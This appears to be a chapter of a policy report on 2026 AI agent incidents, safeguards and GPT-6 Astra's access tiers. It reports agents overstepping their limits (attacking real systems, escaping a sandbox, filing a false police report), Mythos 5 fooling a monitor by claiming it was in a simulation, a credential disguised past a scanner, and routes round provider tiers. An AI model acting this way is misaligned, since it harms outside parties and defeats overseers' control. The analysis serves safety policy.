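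AISI enforced only one barrier, between the agents and its own internal systems, and no agent tried to break through it. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no real-world harm from the behaviour, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

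AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

### Instructions and enforced limits

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In all four, the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

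The worst incident involved Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, it published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed the package. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged that it might do real harm but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

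If testers tell an agent that it has no internet access when it does, the agent may mistake a real website for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore advises testers to instruct the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. It also requires them to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed.

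The incidents differ in what the agents were told and in what the software around them prevented:

| Case | Instruction or claim | Enforced limit | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Use only the specified flaw | Separate sandboxes with no direct internet access | Agents disregarded the instruction and exploited flaws in a shared service |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Claim that there was no internet access | Isolation from the internet, which was missing by mistake | Agents attacked real systems |
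| AISI's cyber range | No rule on how to use the internet | Separation from AISI's internal systems | The enforced limit held, but agents misused the access they had |

Instructions can help, but they depend on the model to follow them. OpenAI's system prompt and scaffold together greatly reduced attacks on infrastructure, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. But the effect varies between models and can fade during a long run. An enforced limit works whatever the model writes, as long as people set it up correctly and the software has no flaw the agent can exploit.

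Monitors can fail too. Anthropic tested several on its three main incidents. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads agents' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. Judging an agent's conduct mainly by the agent's own account is therefore risky.

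### OpenAI's paused long-running model

OpenAI had already restricted one model because of how it behaved in ordinary internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this model, which was built to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying to get past them.

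In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the public instructions, spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and uploaded its results. In another case, it disguised a credential after a scanner had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable by itself. Kaptein and colleagues wanted to address this weakness by judging an agent's whole path.

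OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, after finding that its models tended to lose track of them. A new monitor now follows the whole run and can pause it until the user reviews what happened. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures with these safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

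OpenAI then restored access for a limited group of staff. It did not announce a cap on how long the model may run, and such a cap would have removed the ability the model was built for. The pause was the strictest possible autonomy limit, and OpenAI used it to gain time to build a more selective one.

On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. The same day, it said its agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The two statements are consistent because the agents in that break-in had been running without production safeguards. But they show that a company can protect a model well in one setting while leaving it, or a similar model, poorly contained in another. OpenAI does not say whether the paused model led the attack.

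### Anthropic's decision to cut internet access

Anthropic imposed a blunter limit in October 2026 by cutting live web access from its internal evaluations. It did so because Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around sites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. One agent had sent the police a false report of a murder, according to 24matins' *Anthropic : des agents IA contournent des protections et sèment le trouble* (2026).

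A filter on dangerous subjects would probably not prevent that sort of mistake, because filling in a form is an ordinary task and the request that led to it may have been harmless. The action was wrong because a real person would receive the form. An agent without live web access cannot send it, even if nobody foresaw the problem.

The cut-off is meant to last only until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised better monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behaviour. In the meantime, its evaluations will be less realistic and may miss problems that appear only on the live web. The cut-off applies to evaluations, so it would not prevent similar behaviour when staff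 use Claude for their own work.

Anthropic can do without live web access more easily than its customers could, because a test can often use saved copies of websites, while a customer who wants an agent to book a hotel needs it to use the live site. A provider would more likely have to let a product take some actions on the live web and block others, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent.

### Why teams of agents check less

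The agents that attacked Hugging Face went far beyond their assignments, but teams of agents can also cause harm by keeping too closely to theirs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same work. In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the job among eight programmer agents. All the agents ran on Claude models, and nobody gave them a harmful goal.

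In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety target. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average would be at least $1,445.

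The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Mythos Preview than for a single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models do not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

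Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to others in the group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they found that it would miss sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

To check this explanation, the researchers compared runs in which agents had behaved similarly. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After they adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence for the explanation, although another Claude model labelled the behaviour. The link was much weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently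 explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review one another's work did little, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not solve the problem. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently.

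The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file, including those assigned to others. Together, these changes brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. They did nearly as well on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. On the sepsis task, putting one programmer in charge of safety helped more than the specification did. The specification seems to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious.

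A limit of one agent would also have avoided most of these gaps, but it would have lost the benefits of a team. Using a safety lead keeps those benefits but gives one agent wider permissions than its programming task needs, which goes against least privilege. That trade is reasonable when the agents are working in good faith, but it would be dangerous if an attacker hijacked the lead or if the lead behaved like the agents that coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

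## GPT-6 Astra's access tiers and how such tiers are circumvented

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then released the model on 3 September 2026. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on which abilities require extra protection. OpenAI sells Astra to almost everyone, but how much security work the model will do depends on the customer.

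### A danger threshold based on autonomy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them, without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. A model that needed an expert to guide each step would meet neither condition, even if it knew a great deal about hacking.

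To check for this ability, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra two targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some of the official release's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours of work on the operating system, Astra found a way to raise its own privileges.

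Irregular's outside tests were less alarming. Astra found serious flaws in real products, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's rating therefore seems to rely heavily on its own expert tests.

A cap on subagents might have slowed the browser attack considerably. If all 64 subagents worked for the full 41 hours, they did 2,624 hours of work. Three subagents at a time, the default in OpenAI's Responses API, would need about 875 hours, or 36 days, to do the same work. The evidence on parallel agents suggests that some were likely idle or repeated each other's work, in which case the delay would be shorter. OpenAI did not report a test with fewer agents or less time, and it released the model without a cap on the number of agents or their running time.

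### Standard, Blue and Red access

OpenAI chose to limit which security tasks Astra will do for which customers. Two days before the release, OpenAI announced that a small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced security work, and that customers with Daybreak Blue would follow. Daybreak is OpenAI's range of security products, and Blue and Red are the two levels of its trusted-access programme. The arrangement has since become stricter than that plan. OpenAI's current guide to the programme, which also covers newer models, describes these levels:

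| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Intended work | Reviewing code for flaws, patching, general defence | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, assessing reported flaws | Authorised security assessments, research into new flaws |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
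| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards in most cases | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised cyber models | No access | No access | Access, with separate approval for the newest |

Most Blue customers have to choose between GPT-6 Astra with full safeguards and the weaker GPT-6 Sol with fewer. Sol is cheaper, and OpenAI rates it one level below Astra for hacking. On a test built from recently disclosed flaws, Astra succeeded in 31.5 per cent of cases and Sol in at most 5.5 per cent. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers.

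The system card reports how much the standard safeguards block. With them on, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for *proof-of-concept exploits*, programs that show that an attacker could use a flaw. With Blue access, it completed 92 per cent. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. By these figures, the standard safeguards prevented about 97 per cent of the exploit writing and 90 per cent of the simulated attacks that Astra would otherwise have completed. Judging by AISI's results, only a very tight token cap would prevent as much.

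These tests checked whether the safeguards obstruct defenders, so they don't show how well the safeguards withstand attempts to evade them. Much also remained blocked under Blue access, with Astra fully completing only 3.5 per cent of requests in a separate, broader set of advanced cyber tasks.

### How OpenAI vets customers

Individuals who want Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because the owner could copy it to another device. Anyone who removes the key or switches off the required account protection can lose access and have to verify their identity again. These rules make it much harder to use a stolen password or quietly share an account. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI says it restricts access by high-risk organisations.

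OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. An outside company first verifies the business's identity. OpenAI then checks whether the organisation is suitable and asks about its security skills and planned work. Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's access from one place. By default, software can connect to the newest cyber model only from approved network addresses.

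After a company is approved, an administrator must still enable access for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user must also turn on Daybreak before making a request. The company's other traffic keeps the standard safeguards, so the system applies the principle of least privilege to refusals.

OpenAI also advises customers to keep their first project narrow, name a reviewer and keep people involved in high-impact findings and repairs. This resembles the human review that Shavit and colleagues proposed, but OpenAI's servers do not enforce it.

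OpenAI's vetting has already failed at least once. The company found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and asked them to reapply. It said the error was its own but did not say whether anyone unsuitable had gained access.

### What OpenAI monitors

Astra has a two-stage filter like the one on ChatGPT agent, but it covers hacking as well as biology. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it writes, much as Fable 5's probe does. If they detect a possible problem, the answer pauses on the user's screen until a separate check finishes.

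One rule in this filter comes close to an autonomy limit because it depends on the amount of work as well as the subject. For customers outside trusted access, it blocks "scaled agentic vulnerability research" and work that combines several exploits. But OpenAI does not say how many agents or hours make research "scaled", and the rule applies only if a classifier recognises the work as a search for flaws. It would not stop a hundred agents from writing fraudulent emails, though other rules might.

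OpenAI also looks at an account's behaviour over time. Repeated attempts to combine exploits or search for flaws on a large scale can lead to closer monitoring, a suspension or a ban. OpenAI has trained Astra to follow stricter rules for accounts the company considers high-risk, and to refuse them most work that could serve either attack or defence. In effect, this is a fourth tier, below Standard, to which OpenAI assigns customers.

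A second monitor looks for misconduct by the agent itself, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. It reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step first, so some harm may occur before the monitor intervenes. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to sabotage a task.

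Four private firms tried to break the misuse safeguards before the release, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. They had more information than an ordinary attacker, including feedback on which layer had blocked them. OpenAI's own automated attackers did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Anthropic has the same aim for Fable 5.

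### What separates the tiers

Anthropic's arrangement, which began with Project Glasswing, is simpler. Approved organisations get Mythos and everyone else gets Fable. For security work, OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations, and it changes the safeguards request by request. It has a separate programme for biology.

Anthropic stores all traffic on these models for 30 days, whereas OpenAI still honours agreements not to retain some customers' data. These agreements protect confidential work, but presumably make it harder to reconstruct a slow attack afterwards.

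OpenAI's tiers could in principle differ in six ways:

| Possible difference | Does it separate OpenAI's tiers? |
|---|---|
| Topic | Yes, there are separate programmes for security and biology |
| Activity | Yes, this is the main difference within security |
| Identity | Yes, through checks on people and businesses |
| Number of agents | No |
| Length of runs | No |
| Tools | Only in a few products |

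No public tier of Astra has a fixed safety cap on how many agents can run or for how long. Anthropic has not announced one for Fable or Mythos either. The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* states that OpenAI has tightened requirements on "what agents can do". This probably refers to the rules on approved use, since OpenAI's guide to the tiers lists no such cap.

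The closest thing to a tool limit is Codex Security Cloud, a service that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. OpenAI gives its users access to Daybreak Blue models only inside the service. These models refuse less, but OpenAI runs the loop and the service has a narrow purpose. This combination seems promising, because a model confined to scanning and repairing code is less useful to an intruder.

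The limits on how much customers can use Astra are commercial. Each subscription includes an allowance, and some plans let customers buy credits when it runs out. On 29 October, OpenAI doubled the allowance for agent work on two of its Pro plans without mentioning safety. A user on a cheap plan may well be unable to keep dozens of agents running for days, which gives some incidental protection. But a criminal can pay to get past this limit, and OpenAI has reason to remove it for everyone as its costs fall.

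Long runs can also stop for reasons unrelated to an allowance. OpenAI warned that its new monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks where an agent works for a long time. The user may be able to review the action and continue in ChatGPT and Codex, but in the API the task stops.

### Always-on agents for $20 a month

While OpenAI tightened the rules on security work, it made autonomous agents available to many more people. It introduced dots, always-on agents powered by Astra, on 29 September 2026. A dot has its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers, handles recurring work between conversations and often passes parts of a job to subagents. On the same day, OpenAI began letting developers run agents in a browser it hosts (OpenAI, 2026).

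OpenAI first offered dots to adults on its more expensive Pro and business plans, though the Pro version was unavailable in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. For the first month, the dots' work did not count towards a subscriber's allowance. On 2 December, OpenAI extended access to its $20-a-month Plus plan, Bonifacic reports in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). OpenAI cited improved efficiency, Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI therefore seems to have limited who could have a dot largely because of cost.

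OpenAI could easily enforce autonomy limits on dots, because it runs the loop and supplies the computer. It does give each dot a time budget, but describes this as a setting that guides how long the dot works, and does not present it as a safeguard. The protections in the system card's appendix on dots are of other kinds:

- a confirmation policy that tells the dot when to ask its user before acting, and restricts contact with outside agents unless the user requests it
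- auto-review of certain commands, with instructions adapted to dots
- the same filters on hacking and biology, and the same misalignment monitor, as other Astra products

Most of the tests in the appendix concern hijacking and mistakes:

| Test of dots | Result |
|---|---|
| 16,600 malicious emails among 50,000, spread over 100 runs | No successful attack |
| 2,638 attempts to improve a malicious email after each failure | No successful attack |
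| Permission or scope changed during the task | Correct response in 45 of 49 cases |
| Misleading hints that encourage unsuitable actions | No misconduct in 151 tasks |
| Realistic office work, selected for difficulty | Severe misconduct in 0.84% of cases |
| Series of seven related tasks | Moderate overstepping in 8.6% of cases |
| Series of twelve related tasks | Moderate overstepping in 19.7% of cases |

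None of the 100 email runs had a successful attack, which is a strong result but compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent per run. Human testers also found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It considers the remaining known vulnerabilities acceptable because exploiting them usually takes a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

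OpenAI tested whether longer work makes Astra less obedient by giving it deadlines from four minutes to one year, with a simulated clock and a way to wait. Astra continued despite a warning in 17.2 per cent of tests with the shortest deadline and 15.0 per cent with the longest. This looks better than the Hugging Face incident, where agents with more time were more likely to join in. But the year was simulated, and OpenAI cautions that Astra put less simulated time into its tasks in that setting, so it may have done less work.

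The series of tasks are probably a better guide to everyday use of a dot. The user's permission often changed between tasks without anyone saying so, and the dot had to infer what it could still do. When the series grew from seven tasks to twelve, a factor of 1.7, the share with overstepping grew by a factor of 2.3. The violations were fairly minor, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and none was severe. Still, they suggest that accumulated tasks matter more than the length of the deadline. Starting afresh more often might help, but the dot would lose the continuity that makes it useful.

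Very little of this concerns a malicious owner, but OpenAI did check that its cyber safeguards work as well in dots as in Codex. They blocked 92 per cent of requests for exploits and simulated attacks in both products. For high-risk hacking requests, they blocked 85 per cent in Codex and 87.5 per cent in dots, where about one in eight got through. Account monitoring may catch someone who keeps trying, but the appendix reports no test of whether a dot that works for weeks helps an attacker more than a series of ordinary sessions.

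### Four ways round the tiers

People who want more than their tier allows have four main options. Each affects content filters and autonomy limits differently:

| Route | Content filter | Autonomy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own scaffold | Still covers every request | Provider cannot reliably count agents or end runs |
| Several accounts, or resold access | Still covers every request, but each account reveals less of the project | Every account brings a new allowance |
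| Misuse of vetted access | Partly switched off for that customer | Would still apply if the tier had one |
| Open-weight model | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Running one's own scaffold is usually legitimate, though the GTG-1002 hackers did it too. The user then controls the loop instead of the provider, but the provider's filter still applies. A provider's main remedy is to recognise which requests belong together, as in the cross-account monitoring that Brown and colleagues tested.

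Customer-run loops also weaken OpenAI's monitor for misconduct by agents. If a customer's software sends each request without a lasting link to earlier ones, OpenAI can check the requests and send alerts, but it cannot combine them into one history or automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI does not use this monitor in Chat Completions, an older interface where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. These gaps matter more for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

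### Multiple accounts and resold access

Good evidence shows that attackers use several accounts or buy access from others. Anthropic banned more than one account in the GTG-1002 case, and in another case, a hacker worked for a month with stolen keys. The NCSC blamed illegal resellers in its November warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin's account of the warning does not specify how many attacks relied on resellers or which companies' models they supplied, so the size of this market is unclear.

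OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak access or sharing it with outsiders. For ordinary API traffic, it lets companies label each request with an identifier for the user behind it, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest. This works when an honest company has one bad customer, but an illegal reseller has no reason to label requests accurately. The hardware keys and business checks are stronger, but they protect Daybreak, not the standard tier, where someone can still combine harmless-looking pieces of work from many accounts. OpenAI includes this risk in its threat model.

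Resale weakens an autonomy limit more directly than a content filter, because extra accounts give a buyer more total autonomy but don't make a filter more likely to allow a forbidden question. If a reseller instead puts many buyers behind one account, the cap limits their combined use, but the provider sees their unrelated work mixed together and may have trouble telling which part is dangerous.

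### Misuse of vetted access

There is less public evidence for this route. OpenAI includes compromised accounts and work outside the approved scope among the risks it plans for, but does not describe an actual attack through Daybreak. The verification error shows that vetting can go wrong, but not that anyone exploited the error.

The checks are better at establishing who a customer is than whether a particular job is authorised. A security firm may have permission to test one client's network but not another's, and the requests could look identical. For authorisation, OpenAI relies on customers' legal promises and continued monitoring after approval. It also blocks the highest-risk requests in every tier.

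The number of people with indirect access is growing. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI now lets partner companies build the models into their own products and services for clients. This could benefit many defenders who would never apply for access themselves. But it also puts another company between OpenAI and the person giving the instructions, the difficulty O'Brien and colleagues described with customers' customers. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, but argues that defenders need the access.

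A cap on agents or running time would be most useful here, because it could limit the damage from a stolen or dishonest account even after the provider has relaxed the filter. But it could also hinder vetted defenders, because the work they want to do, such as searching large amounts of code, benefits most from many agents and long runs. A provider could start new customers with a small allowance and raise it as they build a record, much as Gardhouse and colleagues suggest for access in general. OpenAI has expanded Daybreak in phases, but the phases concern who may apply and which models refuse less.

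### Open-weight models

Switching to an open-weight model is probably the most important way around the tiers at present, judging by warnings from the NCSC and the FBI. A provider can do little about it except keep its models ahead of open-weight ones. Astra's tiers are useful only to the extent that Astra is more capable than the best model anyone can download. That gap may still be large, since Astra is more recent than Mythos 5, which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched in AISI's tests. But AISI has not published a direct comparison between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Astra.

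According to Martin, the NCSC found that the hacking software gives a typical attacker no new ability. It works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly, learns from failures at once and costs little to run on a large scale. It therefore gives these attackers labour rather than information they lacked, but an autonomy limit can't reduce that help when the attacker controls the computer the model runs on.

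Defenders have more control over their own systems. The NCSC advises organisations to fix the familiar weaknesses that these tools exploit, such as forgotten login keys and unprotected connections between programs. Once an organisation fixes a weakness, attackers can't exploit it, whichever model they use and however many agents they run.
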